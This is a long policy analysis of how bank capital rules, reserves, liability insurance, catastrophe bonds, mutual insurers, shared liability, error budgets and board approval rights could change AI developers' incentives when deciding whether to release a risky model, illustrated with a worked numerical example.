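The disaster raises the bank's required capital by €1.7 billion until the loss drops out of the ten-year average. This gives the bank a reason to avoid such losses, but the capital requirement rises only after the damage. A bank that has sold a dangerous product for nine years without an accident needs no more capital than one that has sold a safe product. A formula based on past losses would do little to limit risk-taking by an AI developer whose main danger is a disaster that has never happened.

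The formula also counts only the bank's own losses after insurance payouts, so the loss factor doesn't change if a product harms people who never sue.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision allows national supervisors to set the loss factor at 1 for every bank, so that the capital requirement depends only on size. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* shows that Canada uses banks' past losses and Australia doesn't. In March 2026, American regulators proposed requiring less capital for kinds of business that have had lower operational risk in the past, such as investment management, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). This would tie capital to the kind of business instead of the individual bank's record, but it would still rely on past experience of that business.

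### Reserves in the worked example

In the worked example, releasing the model now brings the developer $4 billion and carries a 2% chance of a $500 billion disaster. Delaying brings it $2 billion and carries a 0.5% chance of the same disaster. Because the developer can pay for only $100 billion of the damage, it releases now, even though delaying is better for society.

Suppose a rule makes the company keep another $100 billion in reserve, so that it could pay $200 billion in total. Leaving aside the cost of holding the reserve, releasing now is then worth nothing to the company (4 − 2% × 200) and delaying is worth $1 billion (2 − 0.5% × 200), so it delays. As before, the company would delay at any total between about $133 billion and $400 billion. If it had to be able to pay the full $500 billion, it would withhold the model.

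Holding the reserve also costs money, because investors expect a higher return than safe bonds pay. If each $100 in reserve costs the company $1, the extra $100 billion costs $1 billion. That equals what delaying was worth, so the company no longer gains anything by releasing the model. It withholds the model if the reserve costs any more than that.

The holding cost itself can't encourage delay if it is the same for both kinds of release. Suppose the company can still pay only $100 billion, and any release costs it a flat amount F. Releasing now is worth $2 billion minus F and delaying is worth $1.5 billion minus F, so releasing now is always half a billion dollars better. If F is above $2 billion, the company withholds the model rather than delaying it.

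A charge that rises with the expected harm works better. The expected harm is $10 billion if the company releases now and $2.5 billion if it delays. If the company must pay a share t of that harm in advance, releasing now is worth 2 − 10t and delaying is worth 1.5 − 2.5t. The company prefers delay when t is between about 7% and 60%. In billions of dollars:

| Charge, as a share of expected harm | Value of releasing now | Value of delaying | Company's choice |
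|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 | Release now |
| 20% | 0 | 1 | Delay |
| 80% | −6 | −0.5 | Withhold |

The company can't pay for $400 billion, or 80%, of the $500 billion harm. Charging for all of that unpaid harm therefore has the same result as making the company fully liable.

A reserve can make a company pay more for riskier releases if its size depends on the risk. Suppose a company already has $100 billion and must set aside part of it equal to four times a release's expected harm, at a cost of 5% of the amount set aside. If releasing now has an expected harm of $10 billion, the company must set aside $40 billion, which costs it $2 billion. If a delay reduces the expected harm to $2.5 billion, the reserve falls to $10 billion and the cost to $0.5 billion. In both cases, the cost is 20% of the expected harm.

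The range from 7% to 60% leaves room for error. With a 20% charge, the company still chooses delay if everyone's estimate of the harm is half or twice the true figure. But a mistake about one option can change the decision. If staff put the chance of disaster from an immediate release at 0.5% instead of 2%, the charge for releasing now falls to $0.5 billion, and the company does so. That estimate may well come from the people who want a quick release.

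### Billing each team for its risk

A reserve affects the people who make decisions only if its cost reaches them. Many banks pass it on through internal capital charges, which bill each part of the business for the capital its risks require:

Profit after the charge = profit − (capital assigned × cost of capital)

Suppose two trading desks each earn $10 million a year, but one needs $40 million of capital and the other needs $150 million. If the bank charges each desk 10% a year for its capital, the first makes $6 million after the charge and the second loses $5 million. If the bank based bonuses on profit before the charge, it would pay both desks the same.

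At an AI developer, the charge could apply to the team that launches a model. It would have to be higher than the charge for the company as a whole, because a team's bonus might not fall if the company had to compensate victims years later. With a charge of 20% of the expected harm, the team would show a profit of $2 billion from releasing now and $1.5 billion from delaying, so it would still press to release immediately. The team would prefer to delay only if the charge were between about 27% and 80%.

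The company would also need someone outside the team to estimate the harm. Otherwise, the easiest way for the team to reduce its bill would be to argue that the model is safe.

### When more capital leads to more risk

Requiring more capital doesn't always make a bank more careful. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, pointed out that owners also have their future profits to lose, which they can collect only if the bank survives. Owners who care mainly about profit stay careful when:

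Extra profit from gambling < chance of failure × value of future profits

Suppose careful lending earns a bank's owners $20 million a year more than they could earn elsewhere, and they value all their future profits at $200 million. A gamble would add $15 million this year but has a 10% chance of destroying the bank. It would cost them $20 million on average in lost future profits, so they refuse it.

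Then the regulator demands more capital. The owners now have more of their own money at stake, so the gamble adds only $14 million. But the extra capital is expensive. It reduces their yearly profit to $12 million and the value of their future profits to $120 million. A 10% chance of losing those profits costs them only $12 million, so they accept the gamble.

In the model, this second effect is stronger when owners care enough about the future. A high enough requirement still deters gambling, but it makes banks hold more capital than they would need under a better set of rules. Hellmann and colleagues preferred to combine capital requirements with a cap on deposit interest rates, which would make banking more profitable and so give owners more to protect. As evidence that future profits matter, they cited Keeley's finding that reforms that increased competition among American banks reduced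 the value of those profits and led to more bank failures in the 1980s.

The argument assumes that capital is expensive, which economists dispute. Becht and colleagues object that a proposal by Admati, Hellwig and Portes for dramatically higher capital requirements relies on capital costing the economy little or nothing. If capital does cost that little, a higher requirement hardly reduces future profits, and its main remaining effect is to give owners more to lose.

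The effect of capital requirements also depends on how lenders respond to risk. *Capital Requirements and Optimal Bank Portfolios* (1988) modelled banks that pay higher interest when they take more risk, and so already have a reason to be careful. It found that the effect of higher capital requirements on these banks' choice of assets was generally ambiguous.

### Dividends and lending

A capital requirement does little if owners can take the money out before losses occur. Becht and colleagues note that a company close to insolvency has a reason to pay large dividends or buy back its shares, because creditors can't easily recover money already paid to shareholders.

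Regulators can restrict such payments. In June 2020, during the pandemic, the Federal Reserve barred large American banks from buying back their shares and limited their dividends, then lifted the restrictions in stages over the following year. In theory, such restrictions protect a bank's lenders at its shareholders' expense, because the money stays in the bank to absorb losses.

The main objection to higher capital requirements is that banks will lend less. A bank that needs a higher ratio of capital to risky assets can raise money from shareholders or reduce those assets. Shareholders have a reason to prefer the second, because part of the benefit of any new money they put in would go to the bank's creditors, a problem called debt overhang. However, some of the lost loans may have been profitable only because depositors or taxpayers bore part of the risk, so a fall in lending isn't necessarily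 a sign of excessive caution.

Customers may also turn to lenders that the rules don't cover. Kim and Santomero expected this in 1988, and Mondaq's *Loosening the Reins* argues that it has since happened in the United States, where less regulated firms took a growing share of the market.

American regulators now want to reduce the requirements. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* reports that the 2026 proposals would cut the required amount of highest-quality capital by up to an estimated 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for regional banks and 7.8% for community banks. The law firm expects this to free money for lending, but also for acquisitions and share buybacks, which don't help borrowers. American Banker's *Banks get operational risk relief in Basel proposal* quotes a critic from the campaign group Better Markets, who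 thinks the proposal misses its original purpose. By 1 December, the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize the rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

Outside banking, a government can require anyone who does something dangerous to own a minimum amount of assets or to buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005) compared the two in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

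A minimum asset requirement keeps out people who take too little care because they could pay for little of the harm they might cause. It also keeps out some people whose activity would do more good than harm. In Shavell's model, the best minimum is always below the full harm the activity could cause. Someone whose assets fall just short of that amount already has almost the right incentives, so excluding them prevents very little harm and may lose a benefit.

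Requiring insurance can exclude fewer people who should take part in a risky activity than requiring a minimum level of assets. Suppose an activity has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, whatever precautions people take, which makes the expected harm $10,000. Some people would gain $5,000 from the activity and others $15,000, so only the second group should take part. A rule that everyone must own at least $50,000 deters those who would gain $5,000, because they would expect to pay at least that much in damages. But it also bars anyone in the second group who owns less than $50,000. Suppose instead that people who can't cover the full $100,000 themselves must buy full insurance, at a premium of $10,000. Anyone who can afford the premium may then take part, and only those who would gain $15,000 want to.

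Whether insurance encourages precautions depends on whether the insurer can observe them. Someone with $100,000 and no insurance saves $100 on average by cutting the chance of a $1 million accident by 0.1 percentage points. If that person has $500,000 of cover and the insurer adjusts the premium to the precautions it observes, the same effort saves $500 in premiums. If the insurer can't observe precautions, the premium stays the same however careless the policyholder is. Someone who has paid $10,000 for cover then has only $90,000 left to lose, and so takes less care than they would without insurance. In that case, a minimum asset rule may work better than insurance.

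Shavell notes that firms can borrow against future profits to pay a premium, so he favours full cover for them if insurers can observe their precautions. That conclusion doesn't apply to the worked example, because Shavell's model treats the gain to the party carrying out the activity as the whole benefit. Even after a delay, a premium for the full $500 billion would be $2.5 billion, which is more than the $2 billion the developer would collect, so it would withhold the model.

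Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, assume that precautions make an accident less severe, rather than less likely as in Shavell's model. A complete ban on people who can't pay for the harm may then be best. AI developers take both kinds of precaution, since testing can make a disaster less likely and the ability to shut off a model can limit the damage.

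### How American nuclear operators cover an accident

Nuclear power is the best-known industry in which companies must prepare to pay for a disaster that one company could not easily afford alone. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to carry insurance and to share the cost of a disaster, and it limits their liability. Congress has extended the Act to the end of 2065. The figures below come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, last revised in 2025.

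| Part of the damage | Who pays | Amount available |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Second layer | Operators of all the reactors in the scheme | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same operators | Up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor |
| Anything further | Congress decides | No fixed sum |

Operators buy the first layer from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. The average annual premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025. The second layer costs operators nothing until an accident happens. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), they then contribute the same amount for each reactor above a certain size. If an accident caused $5 billion of damage to the public, the insurers would pay $500 million, and operators would owe about $47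 million for each of the 95 reactors in the scheme.

Nobody has to set aside $15 billion for the second layer, so it avoids the holding cost that made the AI developer in the worked example withhold its model. But victims depend on the operators' ability to pay after an accident. This could be a problem if the accident frightened regulators into shutting other reactors, because their owners would lose income just when they had to pay.

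The most serious American nuclear accident so far was at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and its costs didn't reach the second layer. Insurers had $140 million available and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, with the last lawsuit ending in 2003. They quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. The scheme has worked well for an accident of moderate cost, but nobody knows how well it would work in a catastrophe.

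It works less well as a way of charging for risk, because in the second layer an operator owes the same amount for a badly run reactor as for a well-run one. In the $5 billion accident, the operator of the reactor that caused it would owe about 1% of the shared bill for that reactor. The operator would have other reasons to be careful, such as the risk of losing an expensive plant, but the second layer would add little to them.

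Operators also owe nothing for damage above the scheme's limit of about $16 billion. Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that such a limit needn't make companies careless. A company can never pay more than it has, so a limit well above that amount, combined with compulsory insurance, makes it pay for more of the risk than it otherwise would. This is convincing when the company's premium reflects its own risk, but less so for the second layer, where other operators pay nearly all of the bill.

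But because operators share the bill, they have a reason to watch one another. Many also insure their own plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the industry owns. Trout explains that the insurer's members must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. The institute normally keeps its criticisms private, but when managers at one company ignored its warnings, it took those warnings to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

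## Reserve and insurance proposals for AI developers

Since 2024, several people have proposed ways to make AI developers keep a reserve that grows with the danger of their models. The proposals draw on practices from banking, nuclear power and hurricane insurance. Whether a proposal would change a release decision depends on who holds the money, what sets the amount and what triggers a payment.

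### A percentage of revenue

In 2026 Peter Chatwell, a former investment bank trader who now works on explainable AI, proposed that developers keep a reserve equal to a percentage of their token revenue. This is what customers pay to use a model, usually at a price per token, a piece of text a few letters long. Chatwell's percentages are illustrative. They depend on how capable a model is and how much of its behaviour outsiders can verify:

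| Kind of model | Reserve, as a share of token revenue |
|---|---|
| Specialised, with formal proofs covering over 80% of its outputs | 1–3% |
| General frontier model that has passed standard tests and outside attacks | 5–10% |
| Highly capable model that acts on its own and whose reasoning nobody can verify | 20–35% or more |

Developers would hold the money, and independent researchers would make or check the measurements that put a model in a tier. Chatwell doesn't specify what would trigger a payment. The proposal works mainly through investors, because a company with hard-to-verify models would have to hold more money in reserve, which would lower its expected profits and share price. Chatwell thinks fines would work less well because companies are unlikely to save up for them.

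Anthropic's revenue for the year to September 2026 was about $35 billion, according to the newsletter thezvi. If all of it came from one model in the top tier, Anthropic would have to hold a reserve of between $7 billion and $12.25 billion. The disaster in the worked example costs $500 billion, about 40 times the larger reserve. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) classes a disaster as "societal-scale" once losses pass $50 billion, and the larger reserve would cover less than a quarter of those losses.

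An insurer would hold reserves to pay the claims it expects and, separately, risk capital to absorb losses beyond them. Regulators typically require enough capital to survive a 1-in-200-year loss. If a model has a 2% chance of causing $500 billion of harm within a year, the expected claims are $10 billion, but an insurer covering that risk alone would need close to the full $500 billion. Chatwell's top tier could cover the expected claims but almost none of a $500 billion loss.

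Even so, a reserve of this size could affect the release decision. If a delay for safety work moved the model from the top tier (35%) to the middle tier (10%), the reserve would fall from $12.25 billion to $3.5 billion. Anthropic's junior debt was trading at about 8.5% in autumn 2026, so if safe bonds pay 3.5%, each $100 in reserve costs the company about $5 a year. The delay would then save it about $440 million a year. In the worked example, releasing now was worth $500 million more to the company than delaying, so two years of savings would reverse the choice.

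Revenue is a poor measure of danger, though. At the 35% rate, a start-up with $100 million in sales would hold at most $35 million in reserve, even if its model could do as much harm as Anthropic's. A company would need no reserve for a model it gives away or uses only internally, because that model earns no token revenue.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors receive a high return each year but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for AI. A separate legal entity would hold the investors' money in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors a yearly coupon. Part of the coupon would depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, which doesn't exist yet but would be an independent score of the developer's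 safety practices.

The proposal assumes that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year and would demand four to six times that amount on top, because nobody knows the true risk:

Coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. According to the article, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

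At the initial size, the safety score would hardly affect a release decision. If a poor score raised the coupon by four percentage points, a developer with $100 million of cover would pay an extra $4 million a year, far less than the $500 million it gains by releasing now.

Bonds have a clear advantage over a company's promise to pay because the money is already there and the developer can't spend it on anything else. But Trout and colleagues point out that this makes bonds expensive, and that they provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market. Investors would also know far less about the models than the developers do. A disaster would probably lower AI companies' share prices too, so bondholders might lose money just as their other investments fell.

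AI Frontiers argues that it would be informative if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, because this could mean that the risk is higher than developers had assumed. It could also just mean that investors didn't understand the bonds.

### An insurer owned by the developers

Ordinary insurers have been reluctant to cover the largest AI risks. Citing the Financial Times, The Decoder reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks (*OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*). In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) concluded from conversations with insurers that a few might cover several hundred million dollars of catastrophic risk, for an annual premium of 6–10% of the maximum payout. Cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable.

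Trout proposes a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The law would require each of the few leading developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for specified catastrophes, including biological attacks and the failure of critical infrastructure. The developers would pay premiums to the mutual, which would return any surplus. If they failed to set one up, the government could force insurers to cover the developers jointly, at a higher price.

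The law would also bar developers from using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Large companies often have captives, which can be sensible for routine losses, but a captive has little reason to question its parent's plans. Members of a mutual insurer would have to help pay for one another's disasters, so they would want evidence that each other's models were safe. The mutual could borrow engineers from its members to judge that evidence, as the nuclear industry does.

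At a 10% premium, $2 billion of cover costs $200 million a year. Even if a hasty release doubled the premium, the extra $200 million would be less than the $500 million the developer gains by releasing now. But a mutual can also refuse to insure a model. If the law required insurance, a refusal would force the developer to withhold the model and give up the whole $4 billion gain, so the mutual would in effect have the right to approve releases.

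Mutuals have a good record of preventing losses in other industries, including nuclear power and large law firms. It's less clear that one would work among AI developers, which compete much more directly than power companies do. Members might block a competitor's release to protect their own sales, which would add to excessive caution, or they might all agree to be lenient. Competition authorities might object in either case. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, although the company didn't fund this research.

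### Making competitors share the bill

Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* proposes shared residual liability. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Nobody would set money aside beforehand. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its computing power and AI revenue.

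Suppose there are five developers, each able to pay $100 billion, and one of them releases the model in the worked example. If it causes the $500 billion disaster, the other four owe $400 billion between them. In billions of dollars:

| Option | Expected bill for the developer | Expected bill for the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 2% × 100 = 2 | 2% × 400 = 8 |
| Delay | 0.5% × 100 = 0.5 | 0.5% × 400 = 2 |

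The developer's incentives haven't changed, and it still gains $0.5 billion by releasing now. But a delay would save the other developers $6 billion on average, so they have a strong reason to press the developer to wait and could pay it to do so. They would also have a reason to give away tools that make AI safer, because a competitor's accident would now cost them money.

This would work only if competitors learned about a dangerous model in time, and developers guard their plans closely. The formula would also make a large, careful developer owe more than a small, reckless one, because neither computing power nor revenue measures how well a company tests its models. As with nuclear operators, the other four might be unable to pay after a disaster.

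### Paying the government before training

Some disasters would be too large for even the whole industry to cover. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed that the government insure these risks and charge developers a compulsory fee for each large training run. The fee would rise with the amount of computing power used and with experts' estimates of the danger.

Developers know a lot about that danger but have a reason to understate it. Trout would therefore survey independent experts along with the developers, and exclude each developer's answers when calculating its own fee. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward answers that are more common than respondents predicted. In theory, people then earn most by answering honestly, provided they expect most others to do the same.

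The fees would fund safety research rather than compensate victims, so the proposal is closer to a tax than a reserve. The fee's timing also limits its effect on releases, because by the time a company decides whether to release a model, it has already paid and can't get the money back by waiting. The fee could still discourage a company from training a dangerous model, and a bad release might raise the fee for its next model.

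### Buffers of testing and isolation

Bank rules since 2008 have aimed to protect the whole financial system as well as each bank. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) applies this idea to models that developers use internally, but replaces capital with testing and restrictions. It leaves public releases for a later phase because internal models are often more capable and face fewer rules.

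The amount of protection depends on three measures. The first estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

Compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used model in the industry. The second measure is the number of hours of expert testing, with less weight for testers who work for the developer or have limited access to the model. The third is a score for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

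Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical research agent used by 400 staff. Training it took 3 × 10^26 operations, and multiplying that by its autonomy (0.70) and reach (0.15) gives 3.15 × 10^25. But the developer has only partly disclosed what the agent can do, so Mehta instead uses the cautious ends of the estimates, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach. This roughly doubles the result and puts the agent in the top risk tier.

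| Measure | The agent's result | Standard for the top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at risk | 6.4 × 10^25 | Tier begins at 5 × 10^25 |
| Weighted testing hours | 588 | At least 1,000 |
| Robustness score | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

The developer must then limit the agent's network access, stop it from writing to the company's software pipeline, give it no new users or tools, and bring in independent testers. Testers have spent 1,680 hours on the agent, but 1,200 of those were by the developer's own team, and each of that team's hours counts as only 0.3 hours. To make up the missing 412 weighted hours, the team would need another 1,373 hours. Independent testers with full access would need only 412, which gives the developer a reason to grant them that access.

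These requirements would also tighten when models across the industry were improving quickly and relax when progress slowed. This could reduce the pressure to race and, unlike a permanent restriction, it takes into account the danger of being too cautious.

Mehta accepts that the comparison with bank capital has limits. Testing hours can't cover losses. Accountants can check a bank's capital against its books, but nobody can check a model's autonomy this way, and a developer might manipulate its scores. Mehta suggests standard scoring tables and outside audits, and wants trial exercises before anyone relies on the numbers. The thresholds are invented, so a model that met them wouldn't necessarily be safe.

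### A share of computing power

A developer can also set aside computing power for safety work. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It formed a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests.

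Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk as the company added computing power, because the 20% applied only to what it had secured by July 2023. After a fivefold increase, the same amount would be 4% of the total. OpenAI also published no schedule for the pledge, and no outsider could enforce it. A stronger pledge would set aside a share of whatever computing power the company has at the time, and would require the company to publish the amount used each month and get the board's consent before diverting any of that share.

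Reserving computing power for safety tests can make a useful delay easier, because testers who already have what they need can repeat a test without asking a product team to give up its share. But the reserve doesn't make a hasty release less profitable, and the company can still ignore the safety team's findings.

### Error budgets

Google's software engineers developed a different kind of allowance, the error budget, to settle arguments about how fast to release new features. A service that should work 99.9% of the time may fail for the other 0.1%, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Developers can keep releasing changes while some of the budget remains. Once they have used it up, they release only urgent fixes until the service meets its target again.

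An AI developer could set a similar budget for failures of its safeguards. For example, it could allow 20 confirmed cases per quarter in which a model gives prohibited help with a cyberattack. After the twentieth, the company would fix the problem before widening access to its models any further. Everyone would know the rule before a launch, when it is easier to agree on. An unused budget would also be a reason to release, so the rule could curb excessive caution as well as excessive risk-taking.

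Error budgets work best for failures that are common enough to count. No company could sensibly treat any number of pandemics as acceptable, and not having caused one so far is little evidence about the chance of causing the first. Staff could also stay within the budget by searching less carefully for failures, so someone outside the product team should count them.

### Why cash is not a reserve

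Anthropic could easily afford the largest reserve in the earlier calculation, $12.25 billion. That is about 9% of the $131.7 billion it held on 30 June 2026, made up of $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments.

But Anthropic can spend this money for any purpose, and has promised suppliers far more. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, put Anthropic's cloud computing commitments at about $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. thezvi's own estimate is roughly $800 billion. Even at the lower figure, Anthropic would pay $45 billion to $64 billion a year, so without revenue the money would last two to three years. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the agreements with SpaceX alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available.

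Anthropic should be able to pay many of these bills from revenue, which was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But a disaster might drive customers away while the bills kept coming, and its victims would then compete with suppliers for whatever money remained. If Anthropic owed $500 billion to victims and $450 billion to suppliers, and all their claims on its $131.7 billion ranked equally, the victims would receive about $69 billion, or 14% of their losses. They might receive somewhat more in practice, because suppliers could rent some of the computers to other companies and so claim less.

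A company could turn cash into a reserve by putting it in a trust that can pay only victims. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI was considering a form of self-insurance funded from about $60 billion of investors' money. Unless OpenAI separated some of that money from the rest, it would have only an intention to pay claims from funds it also needed for other things.

### What one company could do alone

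| Measure | Could a developer adopt it alone? |
|---|---|
| Reserve in a trust | Yes, but its competitors would avoid the cost |
| Error budget or share of computing power | Yes |
| Mehta's buffers | Partly: it could score its own models, but not track risk across the industry |
| Catastrophe bond | Yes, if investors would buy it and an outsider would score its safety |
| Mutual insurer | No, it needs other developers |
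| Shared liability or government fee | No, these need a law, although competitors could agree to share liability by contract |

A $12.25 billion reserve would cost about $610 million a year at a 5% annual rate. A company that was the only one to hold such a reserve might charge more and lose customers to a less careful competitor. An error budget puts little burden on a company until it stops a release, but then executives have a strong reason to suspend it. A voluntary measure is therefore more credible if the executives who want the release can't undo it on their own.

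### Objections

Insurers usually set prices from past losses, but frontier AI has caused no catastrophe. Data on smaller accidents go out of date quickly because the models change fast. Trout and colleagues reply that insurers can test current models, much as they can test a company's computer security by trying to break in. The record in other industries is mixed. Nobody would insure against nuclear accidents in the industry's early days, but insurers have since priced them fairly well. The attacks of 11 September 2001, however, took insurers by surprise.

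If insurers can't tell careful developers from careless ones, they can still base premiums on size and type of use. Trout thinks this would be useful because developers may be deploying AI too quickly and too widely. But a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size, so these premiums might discourage good releases along with bad ones. An insurer can partly avoid this problem by requiring specific safeguards, which are easier to check than the overall level of risk.

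It is also hard to agree on what should trigger a payment. AI Frontiers considers three options. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. Paying when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, is faster, but the event may not match the harm. Paying when losses across the industry pass a certain level avoids deciding who was responsible, but it spreads the cost of one company's carelessness among all of them. The first two can work together if the money moves into a protected account when the event occurs and a court later decides whether to pay it out. Holding a reserve also costs money before anything triggers a payment, so it can influence a release decision even while the trigger is in dispute.

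Reserve requirements may favour rich companies, which can set aside billions more easily than a start-up. A requirement that grows with a company's revenue or activity is easier on small firms. But a small firm can build a very dangerous model, and exempting it would leave the public exposed. Barring captives would also help smaller developers, because the largest companies would have to join the shared insurer instead of leaving the others to find cover on their own.

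Insurers are excluding AI from ordinary policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in filings for general liability policies across 49 American states by mid-2026. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses insurers' public statements to compare 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It concludes that the clearest new problem is that so many companies depend on the same few models. One faulty model could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once, whereas insurers rely on most customers not claiming in the same year.

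These exclusions hurt victims, because there may be nobody able to pay them. Their effect on risk-taking is less clear, because a company without insurance has more of its own money to lose. The exclusions mainly strengthen the case for a mutual insurer or a government scheme, which could cover what ordinary insurers won't.

### When the harm is too large to compensate

Anthropic told investors that no single insurer could cover a catastrophic AI incident and that the whole industry might not be able to either, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, which is 4% of the harm in the worked example. No amount of money could compensate for human extinction.

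Trout also doubts that executives such as Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash reserves. Trout is probably right about a fixed sum, but a requirement that falls when a model becomes safer can do more. In the calculation with Chatwell's percentages, a reserve of about 2% of the possible harm came close to changing the decision within a year.

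Setting such a reserve also requires an estimate of the model's risk. If an insurer or a regulator makes that estimate, an outsider sees the test results before the release. Precautions that make a model less likely to cause a $10 billion cyberattack may also make it less likely to cause a disaster too large for any reserve to cover.

After a disaster, even a small fund can pay for emergency housing and medical care while the courts decide who owes what. It may also limit the damage to the rest of the economy. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the September 2001 attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, with only $56 billion of that from lost lives and property. Much of the rest came from fear, and insurers added to the losses by withdrawing terrorism cover, which stopped construction projects and grounded aircraft. If insurers knew in advance who would pay for an AI catastrophe,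 they would have less reason to withdraw cover all at once.

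## How board approval works, and when it fails

Reserves and insurance change the cost of a release, whereas an approval right lets a board refuse a release however profitable it would be. The board can therefore restrain even founders who wouldn't be influenced by a bonus. But directors can use this right well only if they learn what the testers know, and if they care about the people a model might harm.

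### What the rule has to settle

A simple approval rule might bar anyone outside the testing team from using a new model until the board's safety committee consents in writing. Each part of this rule leaves room for mistakes or evasion.

A board approval rule must first define which decisions need the board's consent. If it covered only public releases, executives could use a model inside the company, or offer it to a thousand selected customers, without asking. They could also avoid approval by describing a much stronger model as an update. A better rule depends on what the model can do and who will have access to it, whatever the company calls the launch. Someone other than the executives should decide whether the rule applies, since executives could otherwise avoid the board whenever they expected it to refuse.

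A board that has to approve every small change will soon stop reading closely. A company that makes 50 updates a year might send the board only the handful that add a dangerous capability, remove a safeguard or open the model to many more people.

Directors can't test a model themselves. They rely on a file that employees prepare, so whoever writes it has much of the power over the decision. If the team that built the model writes the file, they may play down the danger without intending to deceive, as may have happened with the Indian loan officers' ratings. A better file contains the testers' own report, a list of the tests they had no time to run, and a written dissent from anyone who disagrees. It also sets out several options, because directors who can only accept or reject an immediate release may never consider a delay, which was the best choice for society in the worked example.

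Directors also need a source of information that the chief executive doesn't control. In banks this is usually the chief risk officer, who oversees risk across the company and can meet directors without other executives present. Timing also matters, because if the file arrives two days before a launch the company has already announced, directors will know that a refusal will embarrass the company and anger its customers.

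The rule must specify what happens if the board does nothing. Some rules treat silence as consent after a fixed period, such as ten days, which leaves the board with only a veto.

A board can also approve a release with conditions. For example, it could limit the release to 10,000 users until testers have repeated the cyberattack tests, and require a new vote after 60 days. These conditions are easier to check than "release with care", because nobody can tell whether staff have met that one. The 60-day vote also makes the board revisit its decision even if nobody reports a problem.

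Finally, directors need some way to prevent or discover a breach. The company could build the rule into its software, so that engineers can't open a model to customers without a code from the board's secretary. Otherwise directors depend on computer logs, auditors and employees who are willing to speak up. Executives can also rewrite the rule if it is only in an internal policy they issued, but they can't amend the company's charter on their own.

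### Approval, veto and dismissal

A board without an approval right may still be able to stop a release by using a veto or by dismissing the chief executive.

| Power | If the board does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval right | The release waits | A slow board holds up good releases |
| Veto | The release goes ahead | Directors may hear about it too late |
| Dismissal | The release goes ahead | It is costly, and a successor may release the model anyway |

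A board that has only a veto must notice the problem, call a meeting and find a majority before the launch, so executives can get a launch through by keeping directors busy or uninformed. If the launch can't proceed without the board's approval, delay hurts the executives, which gives them a reason to answer directors' questions quickly.

Dismissal is the most powerful of the three and the hardest to use. In the worked example, releasing now instead of delaying leaves society $6.5 billion worse off. Suppose dismissing the chief executive would cost society $10 billion, because staff would leave and customers would lose a service they rely on. Even directors who cared only about the public would then let the release go ahead, and a chief executive who understood this could ignore their objections. Staff and investors may also reverse a dismissal, as they did at OpenAI in 2023.

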